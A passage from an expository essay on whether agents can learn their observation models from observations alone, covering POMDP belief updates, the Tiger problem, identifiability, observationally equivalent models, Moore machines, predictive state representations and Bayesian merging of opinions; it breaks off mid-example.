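# Whether an agent can learn its observation model from its observations, and whether preferences can be about hidden states

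## Agents, hidden states and observation models

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. The information is usually incomplete. A robot in an office building may have a correct map of the corridors and still not know which corridor it is in, because its wheels slip and its sensors sometimes register a corridor as a corner. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) begins with such a robot and applies a framework that operations researchers had already developed for decisions of this kind. The framework separates the actual state of the world from the signals the agent receives. A table of probabilities, called the observation model, relates the two, and the agent can use it to work out what each signal is evidence for.

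An agent that lacks this table has only its signals to learn it from. Statistics and machine learning study how much of the table the agent can learn this way, given that it needs the table to interpret the signals. Decision theory and philosophy study a related question, whether an agent's preferences can be about a world it knows only through signals.

### The parts of the model

A hidden state, or latent state, is a condition of the world that affects what the agent observes but is not itself an observation. An action is something the agent can do, and an observation is a signal it receives. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, and the agent's only other information is what it knew at the start. The transition probability T(s, a, s′) is the chance that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The observation model O(s′, a, o) gives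 the chance that the agent receives observation o when action a has brought the world to state s′.

Utility represents the agent's preferences as a number for how good each outcome is. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. In problems with many steps, utility is usually a sum of rewards, R(s, a), and the agent maximises the expected sum, often with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

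A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, consists of hidden states, actions, observations, transition probabilities, an observation model and rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If every observation revealed the state exactly, the problem would be an ordinary Markov decision process. The rewards in a POMDP depend on the hidden state, which the agent may never see.

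Since the agent cannot act on the state, it acts on its probabilities for the state. Its prior is the distribution over hidden states that it holds before any observation. Its belief state, b, is the distribution it holds now, given its history. After an action a and an observation o, the new probability of each state s′ follows from Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

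The sum on the right combines the old beliefs with the transition probabilities to give the probability of being in s′ before the agent takes the observation into account. The observation model then weights each state by how probable o is in that state, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a row of four cells, the third of which is the goal. The other three look exactly alike. Different states that give the same immediate observation probabilities are called aliased. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and the agent stays in place if it hits a wall. The agent starts with a probability of one third on each non-goal cell. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its probabilities for the first, second and fourth cells are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move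 east, again without seeing the goal, they are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. Both observations were the same and fitted the three cells equally well, but the agent could infer that it was probably at the eastern end because it also knew how its moves work.

A belief state is a list with one number per state, so its length stays fixed while the history grows at every step. If the belief state is computed correctly, the agent can learn nothing more about the present state from the history. Statisticians therefore call the belief state a sufficient statistic.

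### The Tiger problem

The field's standard small example is the Tiger problem, which Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman adapted from a classic puzzle in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a large reward behind the other. It can open either door or listen. In the later version by Kaelbling and colleagues, the reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. Listening leaves the tiger where it is and yields one of two observations, a growl on the left or on the right. The agent hears the growl on the tiger's side with probability 0.85 and otherwise on the other side. When the agent opens a door, the problem resets, with the tiger equally likely to be behind either door.

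Start from even odds and suppose the agent hears a growl on the left. Listening moves nothing, so only the weighting by the observation model matters:

P(tiger left) = (0.85 × 0.5) ÷ (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

If a second growl also comes from the left, the 0.85 takes the place of the prior:

P(tiger left) = (0.85 × 0.85) ÷ (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 ÷ 0.745 ≈ 0.970

If the second growl comes from the right instead, the two cancel:

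P(tiger left) = (0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.85 × 0.15) = 0.5

Each growl on the left multiplies the odds of "tiger left" by 0.85 ÷ 0.15, about 5.7, and each growl on the right divides them by the same number. The order of the growls therefore doesn't matter, and the agent only needs to track how many more growls it has heard on one side than on the other.

The agent should listen before opening a door, because opening one at even odds has an expected reward of (10 − 100) ÷ 2 = −45, far worse than the −1 for listening. With a single decision left, and probability p that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p), which exceeds −1 once p is above 0.9. Starting from even odds, one growl from the left doesn't raise p that far, but two do. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy for an agent that starts at even odds and plays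 indefinitely is also to listen until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. When they lowered the accuracy of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the required difference rose to five.

| Lead of left growls over right | P(tiger left) if accuracy is 0.85 | P(tiger left) if accuracy is 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.775 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.865 |
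| 5 | 0.9998 | 0.957 |

Which column the agent uses can change its decision. Suppose its hearing is 0.65 accurate but its observation model uses 0.85. After two growls from the same side, it assigns probability 0.970 to the tiger being there, expects a reward of about 6.7 from opening the other door, and opens it. The correct probability is 0.775, which gives an expected loss of about 14.7.

The same point applies to how a POMDP agent scores actions. The agent computes the expected reward of an action by averaging R(s, a) over its own belief state, so believing that it is in a good state can raise the reward it expects. Cassandra and colleagues reply that the agent cannot deliberately delude itself in this way, since its beliefs come from Bayes' rule and the model. Kaelbling and colleagues make clear that this depends on the model being correct. The agent that overrates its hearing deludes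 itself unintentionally, even though it applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

### Where the 0.85 could come from

The agent had the 0.85 before it heard the first growl, and applying Bayes' rule to the growls could not have changed it. Kaelbling and colleagues define their problem as planning with "a complete and correct model" of the world's dynamics, and they say at the end that they have not addressed how to acquire such a model.

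The agent's designer might have measured its hearing and entered the number, or the agent might learn the number from labelled examples. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) describes the second case in general form. The agent does not know the prior p(s) or the observation model p(o|s), but it has a dataset of observations, each paired with the corresponding state. For the tiger, this means listening, looking behind the door and recording both results. If the growl came from the tiger's side in 850 of 1,000 trials, then 0.85 is a good estimate. The method is sound, but somebody has to see the state while collecting the data, so it cannot be used for a state that nobody ever sees.

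Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau (2007), in *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs*, let the agent improve its knowledge of the POMDP while it acts. The agent starts with a prior over both possible models and states, and updates its beliefs about both from experience. The designer has to supply a prior over numbers like 0.85 instead of the number itself. It is not obvious in advance how much of the final answer comes from the data and how much from the prior.

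*Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (Shaw, Manderson and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent starts with less knowledge. It knows only which actions it can take and which observations it can receive. It must learn the transition probabilities, the observation model and even the number of hidden states from one long record of random actions and the observations that followed. This version comes closest to the pure form of the problem, in which the agent has to learn the model it uses to interpret its observations from those same observations.

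### Identifiability

Identifiability concerns whether a stream of data can yield a given quantity. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2019) lists more than two dozen terms for kinds of identification in econometrics alone. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) starts from the basic sense, on which statisticians roughly agree for models with parameters. In this sense, a parameter is identifiable if the mapping from its values to probability distributions of the data is injective, so two different values never give the same distribution. For an agent with an observation stream, a quantity is identifiable if the probability distribution of the observations fixes it uniquely, so that unlimited data would reveal it. Identifiability does not determine how quickly a finite amount of data would reveal it. Because the agent acts, the relevant distribution covers every observation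 sequence under every course of action.

The Tiger problem illustrates the definition. Suppose the agent knows everything about the set-up except the accuracy of its hearing, q, which is the same on both sides. Single growls give it no information about q, because it hears half of first growls from the left whatever q is. But it hears two growls in a row, with no door opened between them, from the same side with probability q² + (1 − q)². That is 0.745 if q is 0.85 and 0.545 if q is 0.65, so an agent that listens twice each round and keeps a tally can tell these two values of q apart without ever finding out where the tiger was.

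But the equation q² + (1 − q)² = 0.745 has two solutions, 0.85 and 0.15. Longer runs of growls do not separate them, because replacing q with 1 − q leaves the probability of every sequence unchanged. Hearing that is right 85% of the time produces the same distribution of growls as hearing that is wrong 85% of the time. The agent can learn from the growls how far q is from one half, but it can conclude that q is 0.85 only if it already knows that its hearing is better than chance.

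### Predicting, recovering and interpreting

"Learning the observation model" can therefore mean several things, and an agent may manage one and fail at the next.

It may learn to predict its observations. After one growl on the left, the next comes from the left 74.5 per cent of the time; after two, about 82.9 per cent. An agent could collect such frequencies in a large table and forecast growls as well as anyone, with no tiger, door or hidden state anywhere in the table. (Predictive state representations, which make forecasts of this kind serve as the state itself, turn the idea into a full method.)

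An agent may also recover the structure of a hidden process. It may learn that there are two hidden states, that listening leaves the state unchanged while opening a door resets it at random, and that left growls have probability 0.85 in one state and 0.15 in the other. A model can predict well without getting this structure right. Shaw and colleagues compared their own method with expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between estimating the hidden states and refitting the probabilities. In their experiments, expectation-maximisation consistently settled on models that predicted future observations correctly but had the wrong transition and observation probabilities. More data would not always have fixed this, because they also construct two POMDPs that have different dynamics but give the same observation probabilities under every sequence of actions. For some problems,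 including the Tiger problem, their method can recover the whole model.

Even then the agent has a table with two unnamed rows, and it still has to work out which feature of the world each row stands for. The row with mostly left growls means "tiger on the left" if the agent's hearing is better than chance, but "tiger on the right" if the wires to its two microphones are crossed. The growls are the same in both cases. Relabelling, which means renaming the hidden states without changing any observable probability, is harmless if the rewards move with the names. It does harm if the rewards belong to real doors and the agent has matched its rows to the wrong ones. If an agent with crossed wires assumes its hearing is accurate, it opens the right-hand door after two left growls, and its expected loss is about 97.

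Shaw and colleagues also had to take this step when they gave their agent a new goal after it had learned its model. The goal was to reach the middle of a hallway, but no row of the learned table was labelled "middle". They therefore searched the learned observation probabilities for a state that matched the middle, and attached the reward to it. In one version, this was the state where moving left most probably gives the signal for the left end and moving right the signal for the right end. They could link that state to the hallway because they already knew what the signals meant. The method worked once the agent had enough data.

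In the original tiger problem, the penalty is not among the agent's observations, but Shaw and colleagues count rewards as observations when they learn models for planning. An agent that observes the 100-point loss will soon learn which row goes with a loss for opening which door. This ties its hidden states to one more signal, but the recovered probabilities don't determine whether the states are also tied to a tiger, or whether the agent wants to avoid the tiger or the signal.

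This raises two questions. The first is how far an agent's observations can determine its observation model and the hidden states that model refers to, and what the agent must assume before it observes anything. The second is what preferences can be about. A utility function may assign value to states of the world, or only to the agent's actions and observations. If it assigns value to states of the world, we need to explain how a preference can be about states that the agent never observes and perhaps cannot identify.

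## Models that no observation can tell apart

The growls in the Tiger problem fix the accuracy of the agent's hearing up to a choice between 0.85 and 0.15. Other streams of observations leave far more open. Take a sensor on a pump in a sealed room, which gives one reading a day, either 1 or 0. It reads 1 on 60% of days, and the days are independent, so yesterday's reading carries no information about today's. The agent would like to know on which days the pump runs. Here are three models of the pump and its sensor:

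| Model | Chance that the pump runs | Chance of a 1 if it runs | Chance of a 1 if it is stopped | Chance that it runs, given a 1 | Chance that it runs, given a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect sensor | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Noisy sensor | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Unresponsive sensor | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three models give a 1 with probability 0.6. For the noisy sensor, the sum is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3. Since the days are independent, any particular record of n days with k ones has probability 0.6ᵏ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ under every model. Models are observationally equivalent when they give every observation sequence the same probability under every course of action. The agent has no actions to choose here, so these three models are equivalent. With a century of readings, the agent could estimate the 0.6 very precisely but would still have no evidence favouring one model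 over another.

The agent's best action depends on which of the three models it believes. Suppose that sending a mechanic costs 30, that leaving a stopped pump unattended costs 100, and that nobody ever reports back to the agent. After a reading of 1, the expected cost of sending nobody is 0 with the perfect sensor, 25 with the noisy one and 50 with the unresponsive one. An agent that believes the sensor is unresponsive therefore sends the mechanic, while an agent that believes it is perfect or noisy doesn't, although they all have the same data and make the same forecast for tomorrow's reading.

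The trouble is a shortage of equations. Write r for the chance that the pump runs, and a and b for the chances of a 1 when it runs and when it is stopped. The readings fix only

r × a + (1 − r) × b = 0.6

which is one equation in three unknowns. In the Tiger problem, several growls in a row come from the same hidden state, so the agent can learn from how often they agree. Independent days offer nothing of that kind.

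### How equivalent models differ

Some equivalent models differ only in how they label the hidden states, as with the Tiger agent's crossed microphones. Swapping the two states of the perfect-sensor model gives one in which the pump runs on 40% of days and the sensor reads 0 whenever the pump runs.

A trade-off between state frequencies and sensor errors is a deeper ambiguity than the naming of states, since no renaming turns the perfect sensor into the noisy one. The pump runs less often in the noisy model, but the sensor gives more false 1s than it misses true ones, so both models produce 1s equally often. In the extreme case, the sensor doesn't respond to the pump, and r can take any value.

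*Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Amiri and Magnússon, 2025) uses this extreme case in a general argument. The agent sees part of its situation, but its surroundings switch among m hidden modes, as a radio link switches between congested and clear. Each mode has its own transition probabilities and rewards. Amiri and Magnússon prove that for any method of guessing the current mode from past visible states and actions, there is a model in which the guess is right with probability only 1/m. In that model, all the modes are equally likely at every step and have identical transition probabilities, so the past visible states and actions are independent of the current mode.

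Amiri and Magnússon conclude that belief-state methods do not apply in their setting. They show instead that standard learning algorithms, run on the visible record alone, converge to the solution of an averaged environment. Their conclusion about belief-state methods is broader than the proof supports. The proof rules out a method that works in every possible model, but it leaves open how well an agent can guess when the modes do affect the record, as the tiger affects the growls. The guesser in the proof also sees no rewards, although the rewards in their framework depend on the mode. Adding them would not make a universal method possible, because the same construction could make the rewards identical too.

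Equivalent models can also differ in how finely they divide the world. If "running" is split into "running on mains power" and "running on the battery", and both have a 0.9 chance of giving a 1, the readings have the same probabilities as before. The Tiger problem allows a less obvious split. In the usual version, the tiger takes its place as soon as a door has been opened and the problem resets. In another version, the reset leads to a third state, "not yet placed", and the tiger goes left or right at random when the agent next acts. Every sequence of growls has the same probability in both versions. The extra state behaves like an even mixture of the other two, so it is not a copy of either.

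The most extreme model treats the whole history as the hidden state. After each action, the world moves to a new state, which is the old history plus the latest action and observation. The transition probabilities are the agent's probabilities of seeing each observation next. The observation model is perfect because each state produces its own last observation with certainty. This construction works for any process, so an agent can always fit its data with a model in which its sensors never err. However, the model needs a very large number of states. With three actions and two observations, there are (3 × 2)¹⁰ histories of ten steps, about 60 million, and no state ever recurs. The model is degenerate because its hidden state only records the history and so does nothing to explain the observations.

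### Moore's machines

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore studied a version of the problem without chance. A Moore machine has finitely many states, each with a fixed output, and each input takes the machine from its current state to one next state. An experimenter feeds in a sequence of inputs, watches the outputs, and tries to work out which state the machine started in. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) traces how this work led to a discrete model of Heisenberg's uncertainty.

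Moore proved that there is a machine in which any two states respond differently to some experiment, yet no experiment is guaranteed to find the starting state. Four states are enough:

| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | D | C |
| B | 0 | A | C |
| C | 0 | D | D |
| D | 1 | B | B |

Input 0 separates A from B, because the next output is 1 from A and 0 from B. Input 1 separates A from C in the same way. But an experimenter with a single copy of the machine has to begin with one input or the other. Beginning with 0 sends both A and C to D, and no later output can show which of them the machine started in. Beginning with 1 makes A and B indistinguishable in the same way. So if the machine started in A, the experimenter can never be sure that it did.

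The present state is easier to find than the starting one. Moore also proved that if every two states of a machine can be told apart, some experiment determines which state the machine is in when the experiment ends. In the four-state machine, a single input of 0 is enough. If the first output was 0, a second output of 1 means that the machine is now in D, and a second output of 0 means that it is in A. If the first output was 1, the machine started in D and is now in B. An agent usually needs only the present state, since its next action starts from there, but an agent that cares about what happened earlier may also need the starting state, which is harder to find.

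So far the experimenter has known the machine's table but not its state. Suppose the table is unknown too. Experiments then can't identify a unique machine, because splitting a state into identical copies doesn't change the outputs. For example, Calude and colleagues describe a machine with two states that both output 0 and never change, which no experiment can distinguish from a machine with one such state. They therefore call two states equivalent if every input sequence produces the same outputs from both, and they merge all equivalent states. They prove that no machine with the same behaviour is smaller than the merged one, and that any other of the same size differs only in how its states are labelled.

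To prove this, suppose another machine reproduced all the behaviour with fewer states. Then two of the merged states would correspond to the same state in that machine. They would respond alike to every input sequence, so the merging would already have combined them. If the other machine has equally many states, its states correspond one to one with the merged states. The transitions must match too, because no two states of a smallest machine respond alike to every input sequence.

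So the complete behaviour of a deterministic machine, meaning its outputs for every input sequence from every state, determines its smallest model up to relabelling. A finite experiment cannot establish the complete behaviour unless the experimenter knows a limit on the number of states, because a larger machine could match this one throughout the experiment and then diverge. Even when the complete behaviour is known, the real machine may have more states than the smallest model.

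With probabilities, the guarantee fails in general. Suppose the agent reads the noisy sensor twice each day, with the pump in the same condition both times and the two errors independent. It gets two ones on 45% of days, two zeros on 25%, and one of each on 30%. A model with a single daily condition cannot produce this, because it makes the two readings independent and gives two ones on only 36% of days. The smallest model that fits has two conditions, running and stopped, but there are two different models of that size, and neither is a relabelling of the other. In the second, the pump runs on 80% of days, and the sensor gives a 1 on 75% of readings when the pump runs and never when it is stopped. The chance of two ones is then 0.8 × 0.75² = 0.45, and the other figures match as well.

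With only one reading a day, the smallest model of all has a single state that gives a 1 with probability 0.6, and so no distinction between running and stopped. An agent that always preferred the smallest model would therefore drop the pump from its picture of the world. (Whether simplicity is a good reason for choosing among equivalent models is a question in its own right.)

### Which distinctions the observations preserve

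An agent may not need to know everything about the hidden state. Jiao, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Identifiability*, formalize this for an agent whose observation model is given. They group together states with exactly the same observation probabilities, and call the set of groups the observation quotient. A task also groups states, by their right answer. The observations can support the task only if every observation group lies inside a single task group, because no procedure that uses only the observations can separate two states in the same observation group.

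Their example is an idealised camera image of a corridor, without texture, motion or any object of known size. Corridors of different depths can produce the same image. This may not matter for a robot that has to report whether there is a corridor ahead, but a robot that has to report the corridor's depth will fail however large its neural network is.

For two equally likely states that call for different answers, they give the lowest possible error rate:

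error = ½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference in any observable event's probability between the two states. In the Tiger problem, TV for a single growl is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, so the best guess is wrong 15% of the time. For the unresponsive pump sensor, TV is 0 and the best guess is wrong half the time.

Repeated readings reduce the first kind of error but not the second. Jiao and colleagues tested this with two hidden bits, A and B, each a fair coin flip. Each reading was 1 with probability 0.8 if A was 1 and 0.2 if A was 0, and B had no effect. The lowest possible error in guessing A fell from 0.2 with one reading to about 5 in 100 million with 64 readings, while the lowest possible error for B stayed at one half. The errors of a learner trained on 50,000 examples tracked both limits. When they let a learner draw finer distinctions among the readings, its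 error on A fell from about 0.5 to 0.004, but its error on B did not change. After they added a second sensor that responded to B, repeated readings also reduced the error on B towards zero.

Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics here is standard. Their contribution is to use it to diagnose why an agent fails at a task. The agent may have too few readings, a poor learning method, or observations that never contained the information needed to make the distinction. Jiao and colleagues limit the result on repetition to a fixed sensor. It may not apply to an agent that can move between readings, and it didn't apply to Kaelbling and colleagues' agent in its row of aliased cells.

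However, an agent that has to learn its observation model cannot make the diagnosis. "Running" and "stopped" fall into different observation groups with the perfect or the noisy pump sensor, and into the same group with the unresponsive one. But the readings have the same probabilities with all three sensors, so the agent cannot learn from them whether they help to tell if the pump is running.

### State as a set of predictions

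Since equivalent models agree on every forecast, an agent might keep the forecasts and do without the hidden states. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) turned this idea into a general kind of model. They saw drawbacks in two established ways of representing state. A POMDP can carry information forward indefinitely, but its states are only indirectly related to the data, and learning methods tend to work only when they start from a nearly correct model. A model that keeps the last few observations is easy to learn, but it forgets everything older. Their alternative, the predictive state representation (PSR), represents the current state by predictions of what the agent would observe next if it took various actions.

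The basic unit is a test, a sequence of actions and observations such as a₁o₁a₂o₂. Its prediction is the probability of seeing those observations, in that order, if the agent takes those actions. After a history h, the prediction for a test t is

P(t | h) = P(ht) ÷ P(h)

where ht is the history followed by the test. A set of tests forms a PSR if their predictions are enough to work out the prediction for every other test. In a linear PSR, which is the kind that Littman and colleagues analyse, each test t has a fixed list of weights, mₜ, and its prediction is the weighted sum p(h) · mₜ, where p(h) is the list of current predictions. The weights do not depend on the history.

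When the agent takes action a and observes o, it updates the prediction for each test tᵢ in the set:

P(tᵢ | hao) = P(aotᵢ | h) ÷ P(ao | h) = (p(h) · m_aotᵢ) ÷ (p(h) · m_ao)

The numerator is the earlier chance of seeing o and then passing the test, and the denominator is the earlier chance of seeing o. The rule has the same form as Bayes' rule for a belief state, but every quantity in it concerns actions and observations.

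*Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2004) gives a more general derivation. It uses an infinite table with a row for each possible history and a column for each possible test. Each cell holds the probability of that test after that history. Some columns are weighted sums of others. The core tests are the tests in a largest possible set of columns, none of which is a weighted sum of the rest. There is often more than one such set, but they all have the same number of tests, which is the system's linear dimension.

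Littman and colleagues prove that the number of core tests needed is never greater than the number of hidden states in the smallest POMDP for the same system. Suppose the POMDP has n states. Each test then has a list of n probabilities, one for each state, and its prediction is the average of that list, weighted by the belief state. At most n such lists can be linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The core tests are a largest possible set of tests with linearly independent lists, so there are at most n of them, and any other test's list is a weighted sum of theirs. The same weights turn the core tests' predictions into the other test's prediction. The proof also includes a search procedure, which starts from one-step tests, puts another action and observation in front of the tests already found, and keeps each new test that is linearly independent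 of the others. It never needs a test longer than n steps.

The Tiger problem has two hidden states, and two core tests are enough: "listen and hear a growl on the left" and "listen and hear a growl on the right". Their probabilities add up to one, so the agent only has to track one number, the chance x that the next growl comes from the left. If b is the belief that the tiger is on the left, then

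x = 0.85b + 0.15(1 − b) = 0.15 + 0.7b

A belief of 0.85 therefore corresponds to a 0.745 chance that the next growl comes from the left. The agent can update x without any mention of the tiger. The chance of a right growl followed by a left one is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 wherever the tiger is, and the update rule becomes

after a left growl: new x = 1 − 0.1275 ÷ x

after a right growl: new x = 0.1275 ÷ (1 − x)

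Starting from 0.5, the rule gives the same forecasts as the belief state, 0.745 after one left growl and 0.829 after two. The agent can learn the constant 0.1275 by counting how often two consecutive growls, with no door opened in between, come first from the right and then from the left.

To go back from predictions to beliefs, the agent needs the observation model. The constant 0.1275 is the same whether its hearing is 85% or 15% accurate, so x = 0.745 can mean that the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85 or with probability 0.15. The PSR doesn't settle which is right, and for forecasting growls it doesn't have to. (Under further conditions, an agent can recover a POMDP from a PSR.)

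Counting growls on each side works just as well in this small problem. Littman and colleagues use another problem, float/reset, to show what a PSR adds to a record of recent events. The world is always in one of five positions in a row. The action "float" moves it one step left or right at random, except that a move past either end leaves the position unchanged. The action "reset" moves it to the right-hand end and yields a 1 only if it was already there. Right after a reset, the chance that another reset yields a 1 is 1. After one or two floats it is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it falls towards 0.2 as the floats continue. The right forecast depends on the number of floats since the last reset, so no record of fixed length is always long enough. A linear PSR with five core tests gets every forecast right.

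A PSR can be much smaller if its rules can be nonlinear. For float/reset, two predictions are enough: the chance of a 1 from resetting now, and the chance of a 1 from floating once and then resetting. Singh and colleagues also describe a ring of k bits in which the agent sees only one bit and can either flip it or rotate the ring. A POMDP for this ring needs 2ᵏ hidden states and a linear PSR needs 2ᵏ core tests, but a nonlinear PSR needs only k + 1 core tests, which for ten bits is 11 instead of 1,024.

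A linear PSR can also describe some systems that no finite POMDP can. Singh and colleagues cite an example from Herbert Jaeger that has linear dimension 3. This is possible because the weights in a PSR can be negative, unlike the probabilities in a POMDP. In 2001, Littman and colleagues proved that PSRs are at least as general and compact as POMDPs, but they left it to later work to show that PSRs are easier to learn, so the practical advantages were still a conjecture.

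### Bookkeeping or hypothesis

PSRs sharpen an old disagreement in the philosophy of science between instrumentalists and realists about hidden states. Instrumentalists regard a hidden state as a device for computing forecasts, so they consider two such devices equally good if their forecasts agree. Realists regard a model with hidden states as a hypothesis about the world, which may be false even if all its forecasts are right.

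The instrumentalist can cite the pump, for which the three models in the table have the same single core test, "read a 1", with a predicted probability that is always 0.6. An agent that chooses one of these models makes an arbitrary assumption that its data neither support nor count against. Likewise, what the agent hears will never depend on whether the tiger took its place at the reset or at the next action. Jaeger's system strengthens the case, because it has a compact predictive state but no finite set of hidden states behind it. This would be hard to explain if hidden states were what made a stream of observations predictable.

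Singh and colleagues call their table of predictions "the system itself", rather than a model of the system. This is a useful definition for their theorems, but a realist need not accept it, because it equates a system with its observable behaviour, which is the point in dispute. Jaeger's example doesn't refute realism either, since the world behind the observations might have infinitely many states.

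The realist's best argument comes from changes to the sensors. Suppose an engineer is about to install a second, accurate sensor on the pump. Under the perfect-sensor model, the two sensors will agree every day; under the noisy-sensor model, on 80% of days; and under the unresponsive-sensor model, on 50%. An agent that has kept only the number 0.6 cannot predict how often they will agree. The hidden state had a meaning before anyone could check it, and the new readings can prove a model wrong.

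Hidden states also let an agent reuse what it knows. If the agent listening for the tiger becomes slightly deaf and is told that its accuracy has fallen from 0.85 to 0.65, it can update a POMDP by replacing one number in the observation model, and keep everything it knows about doors and resets. In the PSR, the constant 0.1275 would have to become 0.2275. The agent could learn the new value by listening for long enough, but it could not work it out from being told its new accuracy, because nothing in the PSR represents hearing accuracy.

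An instrumentalist can answer that readings from the new sensor are observations like any others. Once installing and reading the sensor is on the list of possible tests, the three pump models make different predictions, so they are no longer equivalent. That is correct, and it means that observational equivalence always depends on a list of actions and observations. But an agent has to choose its model before it has run the added test. Unlike a table of old predictions, a model with a hidden pump gives the agent a forecast for the new sensor.

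The disagreement is hardest to settle for states that no test will ever reveal. Suppose the sensor was unresponsive all last year, nobody entered the room, and the pump left no trace of when it ran. The realist holds that it is still true or false that the pump ran on the first of March. The instrumentalist holds that the agent loses nothing by dropping a claim about that day, because the claim makes no difference to any forecast. The realist can reply that this assumes the agent cares only about forecasts. Even if that reply is right, it gives the agent no evidence about the first of March. It also does not help the agent choose between the noisy sensor and the unresponsive one, which requires information that the daily readings do not contain.

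## Bayesian learning when the meaning of signals is uncertain

A Bayesian agent that cannot tell whether its sensor is noisy or unresponsive can give each model a prior probability and update those probabilities with each reading. This leaves the question of how much the prior still affects the agent's beliefs as the number of readings grows without limit.

The statistician Leonard Savage claimed in 1954 that a Bayesian who gives the truth some probability above zero will eventually learn it, as long as the signals are informative. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) examines this claim because economists use it to defend an assumption in most of their models, that everyone starts from the same prior. They usually argue that people who share enough experience will end up with the same beliefs anyway.

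The Tiger problem shows why the claim is plausible. Suppose nobody opens a door, so the tiger stays where it is, and the agent knows that its hearing is right 70% of the time. Each growl then changes the odds by a factor of 7/3. If 70 of the first 100 growls come from the left, the lead of 40 multiplies the odds of "tiger left" by (7/3)⁴⁰, or about 500 trillion. An agent that initially gave "tiger left" a one-in-a-million chance is now almost certain of it.

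### Agreement about future signals

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem in 1962, about predictions instead of hidden states. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) summarises it. If two people with different priors watch the same sequence, their opinions about its future will converge as long as they agree on which events are possible, however much they disagree about how probable those events are. The largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event goes to zero, so the convergence covers the whole future of the sequence and not only the next signal.

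An online economics lecture, QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, simulates this with a coin of unknown bias. A sceptic starts out expecting heads on 11% of flips and an optimist on 89%, but both think that any bias between 0 and 1 is possible. The coin lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by about one percentage point, and the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any future event has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. Both gave a bias of exactly 0.65 probability zero, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't strictly cover this coin, and the convergence follows from another theorem. If one person is instead certain that the bias is 0.30 and the other that it is 0.75, they disagree about which long-run frequencies are possible, and no number of flips changes either forecast.

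QuantEcon also tracks the ratio of the probabilities that the sceptic's and the optimist's priors gave to the observed record. In the long run, this ratio settles at the ratio of the two prior densities at the coin's long-run frequency, rather than going to zero or infinity. For a frequency of 0.65, that is about 76 to 1 in the optimist's favour.

Suppose one mint makes coins whose biases follow the sceptic's prior, and another makes coins whose biases follow the optimist's. Somebody has one coin and wants to know which mint made it. They can find its bias as precisely as they like by flipping it enough times, but once they know that the bias is 0.65, further flips leave the evidence for the optimist's mint at 76 to 1.

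### The limiting odds

Acemoglu and colleagues study a problem with the same structure. The world is in one of two states, A or B, and stays there. Two people see the same sequence of signals, and each signal is either a or b. In a given state, the signals are independent and a has a fixed frequency p, which neither person knows. Each person has a prior probability for A and two densities, f_A(p) and f_B(p), which describe how plausible they find each frequency in state A and in state B. The densities are continuous and above zero everywhere, so neither person rules out any frequency in either state.

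Suppose r of the first n signals are a. In state A, the probability of that particular record is

∫ pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ f_A(p) dp

and for state B the formula is the same with f_B. The posterior odds of A are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the two integrals.

Now divide both integrals by ∫ pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ dp, which leaves their ratio unchanged. The top becomes a weighted average of f_A, and the bottom the same weighted average of f_B. The weights are largest at p = r/n, and as n grows they crowd ever more tightly around that point. If the share of a signals settles at a long-run frequency ρ, the two averages therefore approach f_A(ρ) and f_B(ρ), and

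limiting odds of A = (prior odds of A) × f_A(ρ) ÷ f_B(ρ)

Neither factor on the right depends on n. Both come from opinions the person held before the first signal, and the signals contribute only the value of ρ.

Suppose Ada and Ben listen for the tiger through the same microphone. State A is "tiger left", and signal a is a growl heard on the left. They share the densities f_A(p) = 12p²(1 − p) and f_B(p) = 12p(1 − p)², which are mirror images. Both expect the microphone to be right 60% of the time, and both think the probability that it is better than chance is about 0.69. Ada's prior for "tiger left" is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.1.

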